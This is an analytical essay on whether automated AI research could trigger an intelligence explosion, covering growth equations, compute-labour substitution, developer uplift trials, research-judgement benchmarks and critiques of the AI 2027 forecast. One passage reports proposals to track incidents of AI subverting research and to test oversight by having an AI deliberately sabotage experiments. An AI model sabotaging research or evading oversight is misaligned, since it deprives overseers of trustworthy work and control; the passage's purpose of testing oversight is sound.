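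Capability scores have trend breaks too, although Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one roughly twofold speed-up, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both may come from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. In that case, Anthropic's speed-up would reflect one unusually productive idea and reveal little about how progress responds to research effort in general.

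So steady growth was a reasonable approximation for older data but is a poor one for 2026. Using the latest growth rate isn't enough to fix this. Researchers need a record of research effort that includes AI labour, and an estimate of how long research takes to improve a finished model.

### Reading the exponent from a log slope

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a more direct test, which is to plot the rate of improvement against capability on logarithmic scales and measure the slope. A slope of 1.2 means that the rate of improvement rises by 1.2 percent when capability rises by 1 percent. If the slope stays above 1 by some margin, capability becomes infinite in finite time. They argue that companies and regulators could run such tests on benchmark scores and records of resource use, without a simulation.

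The mathematics of the threshold is sound, but the slope depends on where the capability scale starts. Jafari and colleagues wrongly say that adding a constant to every score leaves the slope unchanged. Suppose an AI system's capability doubles every year, so that its rate of improvement doubles too. The table uses invented scores to show the slope over each year.

| Capability scores in successive years | Slopes over the three years |
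|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2, 3, 5, 9 (one point added) | 1.7, 1.4, 1.2 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 7.5 (half a point subtracted) | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 |

The same progress looks exponential, explosive or slowing, depending on an arbitrary constant added to the capability scores. The constant matters less as scores grow, so the threshold is still valid in the distant limit, but researchers only have data from the early part of the curve. The standard scale that Jafari and colleagues propose makes this worse because it sets capability to zero on a reference date, where its logarithm is undefined. Soon after that date, the slope is near zero for almost any smooth growth path.

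Algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem because it has a natural zero, so twice the efficiency always means half the compute. But its slope is still hard to interpret while outside inputs are growing. Any steady exponential growth has a slope of exactly 1, so both explanations of the invented history would give 1. That differs from the slope either explanation would give with fixed research effort or after full automation on fixed chips. With fixed research effort, the slope would have been 0.2 if β = 0.8 and 0.8 if β = 0.2. After full automation on fixed chips, it would be 1.2 if β = 0.8 and 1.05 if β = 0.2.

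Jafari and colleagues give resources such as compute and data their own exponents, which is the right way to separate the effects of resources from feedback. Estimating those exponents requires periods when the resources grew at different rates from one another and from capability. Without such periods, a company that bought chips ever faster could show a slope above 1 even if its AI contributed nothing to research.

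## What experiments and company data can reveal about automated research

Past growth provides little evidence about automated research, because AI did hardly any research before 2025. Past growth can't show whether AI labour can make up for scarce chips, or how much AI raises a research team's output. Experiments can help, because the experimenter can vary one input while holding the others fixed.

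### Replacing chips with researchers

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much a lab changes its mix of computing power and researchers when their relative price changes. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, a lab that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much computing power per researcher. That is four times as much at σ = 2 and about 1.4 times as much at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0, neither input can replace the other, so the ratio stays the same.

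After automation, σ also determines how much a lab gains from adding many AI researchers without adding chips. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when only labour increases, using invented numbers and giving labour and computing power equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
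| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, the speed-up has a ceiling, but it can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the ceiling at about 30-fold for σ = 0.83. Scarce chips could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large speed-up first.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for fully automated research on fixed chips:

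- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when the return to research, λ/β, is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the return to research multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone would then already produce an explosion.

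### Two estimates of σ

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each lab's computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. If the labs minimise costs, the slope of this relationship is σ.

The first version of the model has two inputs, labour and raw computing power, and gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. Each time computing power halved in price relative to wages, labs used about six times as much of it per employee. Labour and computing power therefore look like strong substitutes.

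The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more chips. Better algorithms don't raise the number of experiments, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the full training run by the same proportion. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

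The answers differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, this suggests labs were replacing staff with chips. If experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests labs had no substitute for them.

Neither estimate is secure. No yearly figures for research compute were available, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were a different constant, σ would be unaffected, but a ratio that changed over time would alter it. The assumption is especially damaging to the second version because it makes the number of large experiments the same every year. The research-compute data then cancel out of the equation, and the estimate reflects only how headcount moved with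 relative prices after accounting for the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this second estimate could be badly wrong. But they also point out that adding training compute to the regression changed σ drastically, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were right.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. They estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of research effort, which leaves one third for labour. Even in the middle case, σ = 1, all their estimates of the return to research fall below 1 when multiplied by labour's share.

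They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves an algorithm. They would also test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment would help in choosing between the two versions of σ. If experiments of a fixed size remain informative as the largest models grow, raw computing power is the right input. If experiments must always be at least a thousandth of the size of the largest model, the second version applies, because the compute they need grows in step with the largest training runs.

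Other experiments would vary training data and algorithms separately. Ho and Whitfill think a software intelligence explosion would be less likely if most past progress came from better data. They don't expect experiments to resolve everything, since a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as a leading lab's training run, and good experimental results can still be used in a flawed model of AI progress.

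Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of both labour and compute. This would be expensive with human staff but cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be a weak test of σ. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33 percent if σ = 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ = 2, and few managers could tell the difference. A tenfold increase would make the difference clear, multiplying effort by 1.8 if σ = 0.5 and by 4.3 if σ = 2, which is a reason to run the experiment with AI labour.

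The question about doubling both inputs could be more useful, because the answer doesn't depend on σ. Research effort would double and the pace of discovery would rise by a factor of 2^λ, so even a rough answer would help separate λ from β.

### Measuring uplift when nobody wants to work without AI

The best evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

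METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Tasks took 18 percent less time among the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4 percent less among the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who and what was missing from the data:

- Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals.
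- Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
- Some developers worked on other things while their AI agents ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

The first two problems probably make the measured benefit too small, and they will get worse as AI improves. Trials that compare AI with no AI are therefore most reliable when AI has little effect.

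Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. Across three wordings of the question, the median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The median answer for speed was higher, at 3 times. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although METR's trial found a slowdown at about that time. The difference is a reason for caution, though the two results don't directly contradict each other because the groups did different work. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

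Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 people on Slack. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, so their answers would reflect speed more than value. METR recommends that companies ask about value, and that they survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the people using the tools.

### From faster tasks to faster research

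Speed overstates value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lets a researcher do 57 hours of ordinary research in 38 hours. The researcher spends the remaining two hours of a 40-hour week on a data dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand but is worth only 10 hours of ordinary research. The week contained 137 hours of work measured by speed, an uplift of 3.4, but only 67 hours measured by value, an uplift of 1.7.

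Even a gain in value for one kind of task may hardly change a team's total output. The economist Benjamin Jones shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that the effect depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit the team's output. If coding takes 40 percent of a team's time and becomes four times as fast, and projects still need the same mix of tasks, the team works 1.43 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 1.67.

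The need for chips reduces the gain further, as in the threshold calculation. If labour counts for a third of research effort, σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, a team that works 1.43 times as fast improves algorithms only 6 percent faster. These values are illustrative, but they show how a fourfold uplift in coding could barely speed up discovery.

By the same reasoning, the 1.7-fold acceleration implied by METR's November estimate would require AI to make all research labour about five times as productive, even if λ = 1. Anthropic's staff reported a smaller uplift in the spring, so either uplift has risen a lot since then, or AI also helps in ways this calculation misses, such as by getting more out of each experiment.

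### Research judgement as a saving in compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research judgement, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, whose earlier results had influenced the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Their benchmark has eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts.

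The AI system under test describes an experiment to a coding agent, a second AI system that writes all the experiment code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The tested system then chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Every run uses the same coding agent, so good coding cannot hide poor judgement. Human experts work under the same rules with the same agent. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

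The main measure is how much chip time a system needs to match the expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, a multiplier of 2.3 with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. As a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model. The model's estimated chance that improving research judgement alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

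But the quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating. Both trends could be right if progress within a run slows towards the end. Suppose, for illustration, that results improve in proportion to chip time raised to the power 0.2. Then a result 15 percent better takes twice the chip time, and one twice as good takes 32 times as much. Steady improvement in results would therefore produce rapid growth in the multiplier once AI systems reached the flat part of the experts' curve. In that case, the break in December 2025 may partly reflect the 40-hour budget, and a longer or shorter test could give a different doubling time.

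Jaffe and Sherburn report several other findings that bear on the forecasts:

- None of 540 final submissions by AI systems contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the test doesn't show that AI is worse than people at inventing things. It may simply be too short for invention.
- On four problems, hiding the scoring rule cut the multipliers of two AI systems by roughly half. Leading labs' research rarely comes with a clear score, although with so few problems neither drop was statistically significant.
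- An older system, Claude Opus 5.0, used chips about 1.4 times as efficiently when it had to think more between experiments. This is direct evidence that thinking can replace some computing power, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no benefit.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking AI systems to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best system agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. So a multiplier above 1 for experiments doesn't mean that AI has matched people at research judgement as a whole.

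### How far spending on agents goes

AI agents could also beat experts over a week and still be unable to replace them over a year. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches, while people pick slowly but can reach every apple.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can find only 30 percent of the remaining improvements, and each week it finds half of those it has not yet found. A person costs the same and each week finds 10 percent of all the improvements still left. After two weeks the agent has found 22.5 percent and the person 19 percent, and the person catches up just before the end of the third week. After six weeks of work the agent has found less than 30 percent and the person 47 percent, so hiring two agents for three weeks is much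 worse than hiring two people.

In this model, each new agent causes a one-off jump in progress, after which the rate returns to what people can achieve. In most feedback models, better AI instead raises the rate of progress for as long as other conditions stay the same. Whether agents could sustain an acceleration by themselves depends on how many easy improvements remain.

METR turned the crossing point into a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. In July 2026 METR estimated it for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI judge's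 reading of the code.

METR then let six AI systems spend up to $10,000 each on improving one of the contest's later records. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, giving it a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster, giving it a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, and rejected the rest as brittle or useless. For comparison, people had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest.

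The horizon depends heavily on what human progress costs. If 1 percent costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The size of the improvement is the same in both cases, so it may be a safer input for a model than the horizon. The experiment tested agents working alone, and people who use agents may do considerably better.

TasteVal and the speedrun tested different systems from different starting points, so their results may not conflict as they seem to. Opus 5.5 is newer than the systems in the speedrun, and TasteVal's problems were new, so nobody had already made the easy improvements. The speedrun is more like the work at leading labs in that respect, because they have already optimised their own algorithms heavily, but its training runs are tiny compared with theirs.

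In the contest, the labour needed for a 1 percent gain also stayed about the same while training speed doubled. This unexpected result implies that the difficulty exponent, β, is close to zero, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

### What companies could publish

AI companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like the companies to measure and share. The table groups their main requests by the uncertainty the data would reduce.

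| Unknown | Weakness of current evidence | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain training compute since 2024 | Training compute of newer models |
| Growth in research effort | Headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and no spending series exists | Staff by role and seniority, compute used for experiments, total research spending with a suitable price index |
| Substitution between labour and chips, σ | Two estimates that contradict each other | Randomised experiments or a survey of managers |
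| Response of research effort to better AI | Self-reported uplift, and almost no data on spending on AI researchers | Spending on running AI for research, trials of more capable models, performance on real training problems |
| Response of capability to better algorithms | Assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale | Efficiency gains measured at several scales |

The response of research effort to better AI is the least certain of these. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding, but not the share itself, which could now be anything from almost zero to 100 percent. By the more favourable of the earlier estimates, reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration takes about half of the research budget, or three quarters of research compute if chips account for two thirds of that budget. If OpenAI published its current share, readers could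 see how close it is to that threshold.

Even that percentage could be misleading. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task cheaply or not do it at all. A lab could then get a lot of value from agents while spending little on them. More copies of the same agent would add little, but a better agent could take on new tasks, and the spending share would not show how valuable that would be.

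A trial comparing model versions would measure this more directly. Researchers who refuse to work without AI might agree to use last month's model for some tasks, which would reduce the selection problem that affected METR's second trial. However, the confidence interval for the new developers in that trial extended about 12 percentage points either side of the estimate. Distinguishing the 15 percent threshold from the rough current estimate of 9 percent would require an interval of about 3 points either side, which would take about 16 times as much data. Comparing models five index points apart would be easier, because rates of 15 and 9 percent would imply uplifts of 2.0 and 1.5.

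In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the effects of automation more broadly, by recording capital's share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI subverts the research process. They want to know whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work. They also recommend that companies test their oversight by instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments and seeing whether anyone notices.

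Companies have started to publish some data on automated research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on staff productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee AI agents. OpenAI has reported on the pace of experiments and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what level of any measure would lead it to limit automation.

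## Whether the equations matter more than the parameter values

Even if AI companies published all the data outsiders want, modellers would still have to choose their equations. A Monte Carlo simulation keeps those equations fixed, so critics say its range of results understates the real uncertainty.

The choice of equations and the choice of parameter values are not fully separate, because leaving a term out of an equation is the same as setting its parameter to zero with complete confidence. The AI Futures Project did this by accident when it left rising difficulty out of its first model, and randomly sampling the other parameters would not have revealed the mistake.

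### Faster than exponential, but no singularity

After full automation, most of the models use the equation dA/dt = kA^r. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that the two results always occur together in these models only because the equation is a power law.

He replaces the power law with an arbitrary positive function, dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level, A₀, all the way to infinity is

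t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A^r, it is finite exactly when r is above 1. But for f(A) = A log A, the integral grows without limit, like log(log A). The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. Ord thinks this equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, for instance because they learn a little from one another. If the logarithm is squared, so that f(A) = A (log A)², the integral is finite and there is a singularity again.

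The table uses invented numbers to compare three equations. In the first, a power law, the growth rate is A^0.1, which is the familiar case of r = 1.1. In the second, it is 1 + 0.1 log A. Both rates start at 100 percent a year and at first rise equally fast as A increases. The third equation matches the first until growth reaches 300 percent a year, then stays at that rate.

| Years elapsed | A with power law | A with logarithm | A with capped power law |
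|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 657 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 10 billion | 2.2 million | 65 million |
| 10 | No finite value | 29 million | 1.3 billion |

After two years the power law and the logarithm differ by less than 2 percent, far too little to detect in data on AI progress. A forecaster who drew r at random would never produce either of the other two paths.

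### How long one round of improvement takes

Ord's more serious objection concerns the generation time, the length of one round of improvement, which most models other than Burtsev's leave out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1. If A grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose that improvements arrive in rounds of three months, and that each round adds three months of growth at the rate that applied when the round began. A is then 3.7 after one year, about 3,200 after two, and a number with 48 digits after three. A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount.

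A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds have to shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, more than 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. If they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, all of them finish within about 1.6 years, and a singularity follows even if each round adds only the same fixed amount.

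Ord doubts that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Some loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it, take seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI takes over research and rounds become shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off near some ceiling. The capped column in the table has this shape, except that it doesn't level off.

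Whether there is a singularity depends on f over its whole range, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule one out. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would stay finite at every date. Many people would nevertheless conclude from those first three months that it was heading for a singularity. Ord still counts a measured response above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

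### What defenders of power laws can answer

Ord himself offers part of the defence when he says that a model can be useful over a limited range, even if A never becomes infinite. Biologists use exponential growth to describe young populations that will eventually run out of food. If a power law fits while efficiency improves a millionfold, it explains most of what people wanted to know.

The logarithmic case also holds only under narrow conditions, since even mild duplication of work or rising difficulty would push growth out of it. Ord says it would be little more than a footnote without the argument about rounds. That argument matters less when rounds are short compared with the pace of progress. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its speaker, the feedback arrives in steps of about a tenth of a second, and engineers can usually treat the rise in volume as continuous. A smooth equation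 would work equally well for AI research if a round took a week and efficiency doubled once a year, but badly if a round took six months and efficiency doubled every month.

So the power law is reasonable for studying whether progress would speed up at first, but not how far it would go, because that depends on where growth stops following the equation. Whether progress would speed up may be the more urgent question. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would fit a decade of progress into each year.

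### The curve behind the AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project had to choose a curve for *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. Its simpler forecasting method extended the trend in time horizon until AI became a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. The method gave 45 percent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. In a 2025 critique, Titotal argued that this choice produced much of the result that readers would attribute to the data.

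The doubling times on this curve form a geometric series, so the time horizon becomes infinite after

current doubling time / 0.1

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the current doubling time is 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite in 45 months, whatever it is today. AI that could manage only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach that point on the same day as AI that could manage 15-minute tasks. The date depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, since 5 percent would give 90 months and 15 percent would give 30, but the original simulation included no uncertainty in it.

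*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. By that rule, starting from 15 nanoseconds would put the infinite time horizon about 163 years away. This makes the curve coherent, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last.

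The forecasters concede that their thinking was underdeveloped when they published, and they now believe they should have given accelerating curves more than 45 percent. They argue that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that longer tasks rely more on skills that transfer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes extra specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. However, when Lifland compared the curve with his own sense of how hard each doubling should be, he found it too aggressive at short time horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because none of the other functions he tried was both better and comparably simple.

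The response therefore defends acceleration better than it defends this particular curve. Even acceleration is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than it seems. Ord compares time horizon to the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. An infinite time horizon could simply mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests.

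Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had slowed research in the past. The cause was the formula used to fill in the years between two estimates of AI's effect on research speed. Lifland's median estimates were that AI sped up research 1.1-fold at the start and would speed it up 8.5-fold once the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between, the published code gave 3.06, whereas the formula he had intended gives 1.87. Correcting the formula made the median arrival date nine months later, with both estimates unchanged. This correction and fixes for other problems that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had raised together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

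### How far remodelling moved the forecast

The AI Futures Project then replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. At median parameter values, the old model had predicted the superhuman coder for January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 with steady doubling. The new one predicted December 2031, three to five years later. The group said that improvements to the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The table shows the group's rough breakdown of the five-year difference.

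| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding, including the correction for rising difficulty | 2 years |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| Slower assumed growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates | 1 year |

The first two rows account for three of the five years and are mostly changes to the equations. Only 0.6 years came from measured time horizons rising more slowly than the old model had predicted.

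This is good evidence for the critics, but 2026 went differently. Early in the year, revised parameter values moved the AI Futures Project's dates more than the August rebuild by Lifland and colleagues did, and METR's November estimate moved Lifland's dates further still. Remodelling may have mattered most in 2025 because the first model was new and contained mistakes. The equations may also still contain a large mistake that nobody has found.

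### Testing curves against the data

Modellers could choose the curve that best fits the data. Epoch AI tried this in April 2026 with four measures of capability: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another from WeirdML, a benchmark in which AI systems write machine-learning code.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all other models. A third allowed a single break at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved smoothly upwards, ending with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

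A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve on data it had not yet been fitted to. For the capabilities index, Epoch fitted the curves to results up to June 2024 and measured how far they missed later results. It then added one more result, refitted the curves, and so on to the end of the record. The main score was the typical error over the next six months. Epoch also checked whether leaving out one result, or a tenth of the record, would change which curve ranked first.

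The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, perhaps because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted that setting. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

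The test gives fairly strong evidence against steady progress since 2023 on the other three measures. It does much less to separate the faster curves, since several of them did nearly as well as the best one on each measure. In the long run, the two lines imply that progress continues at its new, faster pace, while the hyperbola implies that the score becomes infinite. Epoch scored predictions at most 12 months ahead, when such curves can still be close together. Titotal had found the same problem with METR's data in 2025. Two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a few months.

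The winning curve is also weak as a forecasting tool. Epoch could draw two lines because it already knew that reasoning models had arrived in 2024. Nobody could have used the curve in 2023 to predict that shift, and it doesn't indicate when the next change will come.

The choice of scale also matters, because progress can accelerate on one reasonable scale and be steady on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Choosing between a score and its logarithm doesn't affect the test for a singularity, because if one becomes infinite, so does the other.

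### Gains that appear only at large scale

The research equation describes algorithmic efficiency with a single number, A. That works if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

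Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7 times. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, so something else had to explain most of it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they can account for to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. On a log scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain in their extrapolated reconstruction.

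If they are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm researchers use as the reference. If nobody had discovered anything since the Transformer but training runs had kept growing, efficiency would have risen every year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to the first Transformer. Both descriptions would be correct, and a wider range on the growth of A wouldn't reconcile them.

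On a fixed stock of chips, only new discoveries would raise efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and that larger runs alone account for a 1.9-fold rise in efficiency. Discoveries then account for only a 1.6-fold rise, and the return to research falls from 1 to about 0.42. An AI researcher on fixed chips might still make a discovery as important as the Transformer. It would deliver its full gain at the current scale straight away, but the gain would not keep growing afterwards. If most progress comes from a few discoveries of this kind, a smooth equation may be a poor guide to progress in any particular year.

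### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

In the standard research equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates how odd this is using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

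Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip running AI does on those tasks. With staff and chips fixed, progress can sustain an acceleration only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and a fixed amount of AI labour can't keep up with rising difficulty. Each kind of progress has its own return, and the smaller one decides the outcome:

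return on efficiency = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

return on capability = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the human-only share from time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The table gives the results of 200,000 simulation runs. The central estimate is calculated from the best guess for each input.

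| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 percent |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is a share of runs and not the probability of an explosion. The result is more useful for comparing a change to the equations with a change to a parameter value. In this case, the efficiency growth rate matters much more than the extra equation for the capability condition. Adding that condition lowers the share of explosive runs from 56 to 49 percent, while going from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates to the fastest raises it from 0 to 85 percent. Learning the efficiency growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs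 would remove 24 percent.

But some of the disagreement about that number is about model structure. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth, three of which are close to 1 when expressed as continuous yearly rates. The fourth, 0.09, counts only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction that don't depend on scale. Using that estimate alone would give a return on efficiency of about 0.1 and make an explosion almost impossible. Averaging the four in a simulation treats a disagreement about what efficiency means as measurement error.

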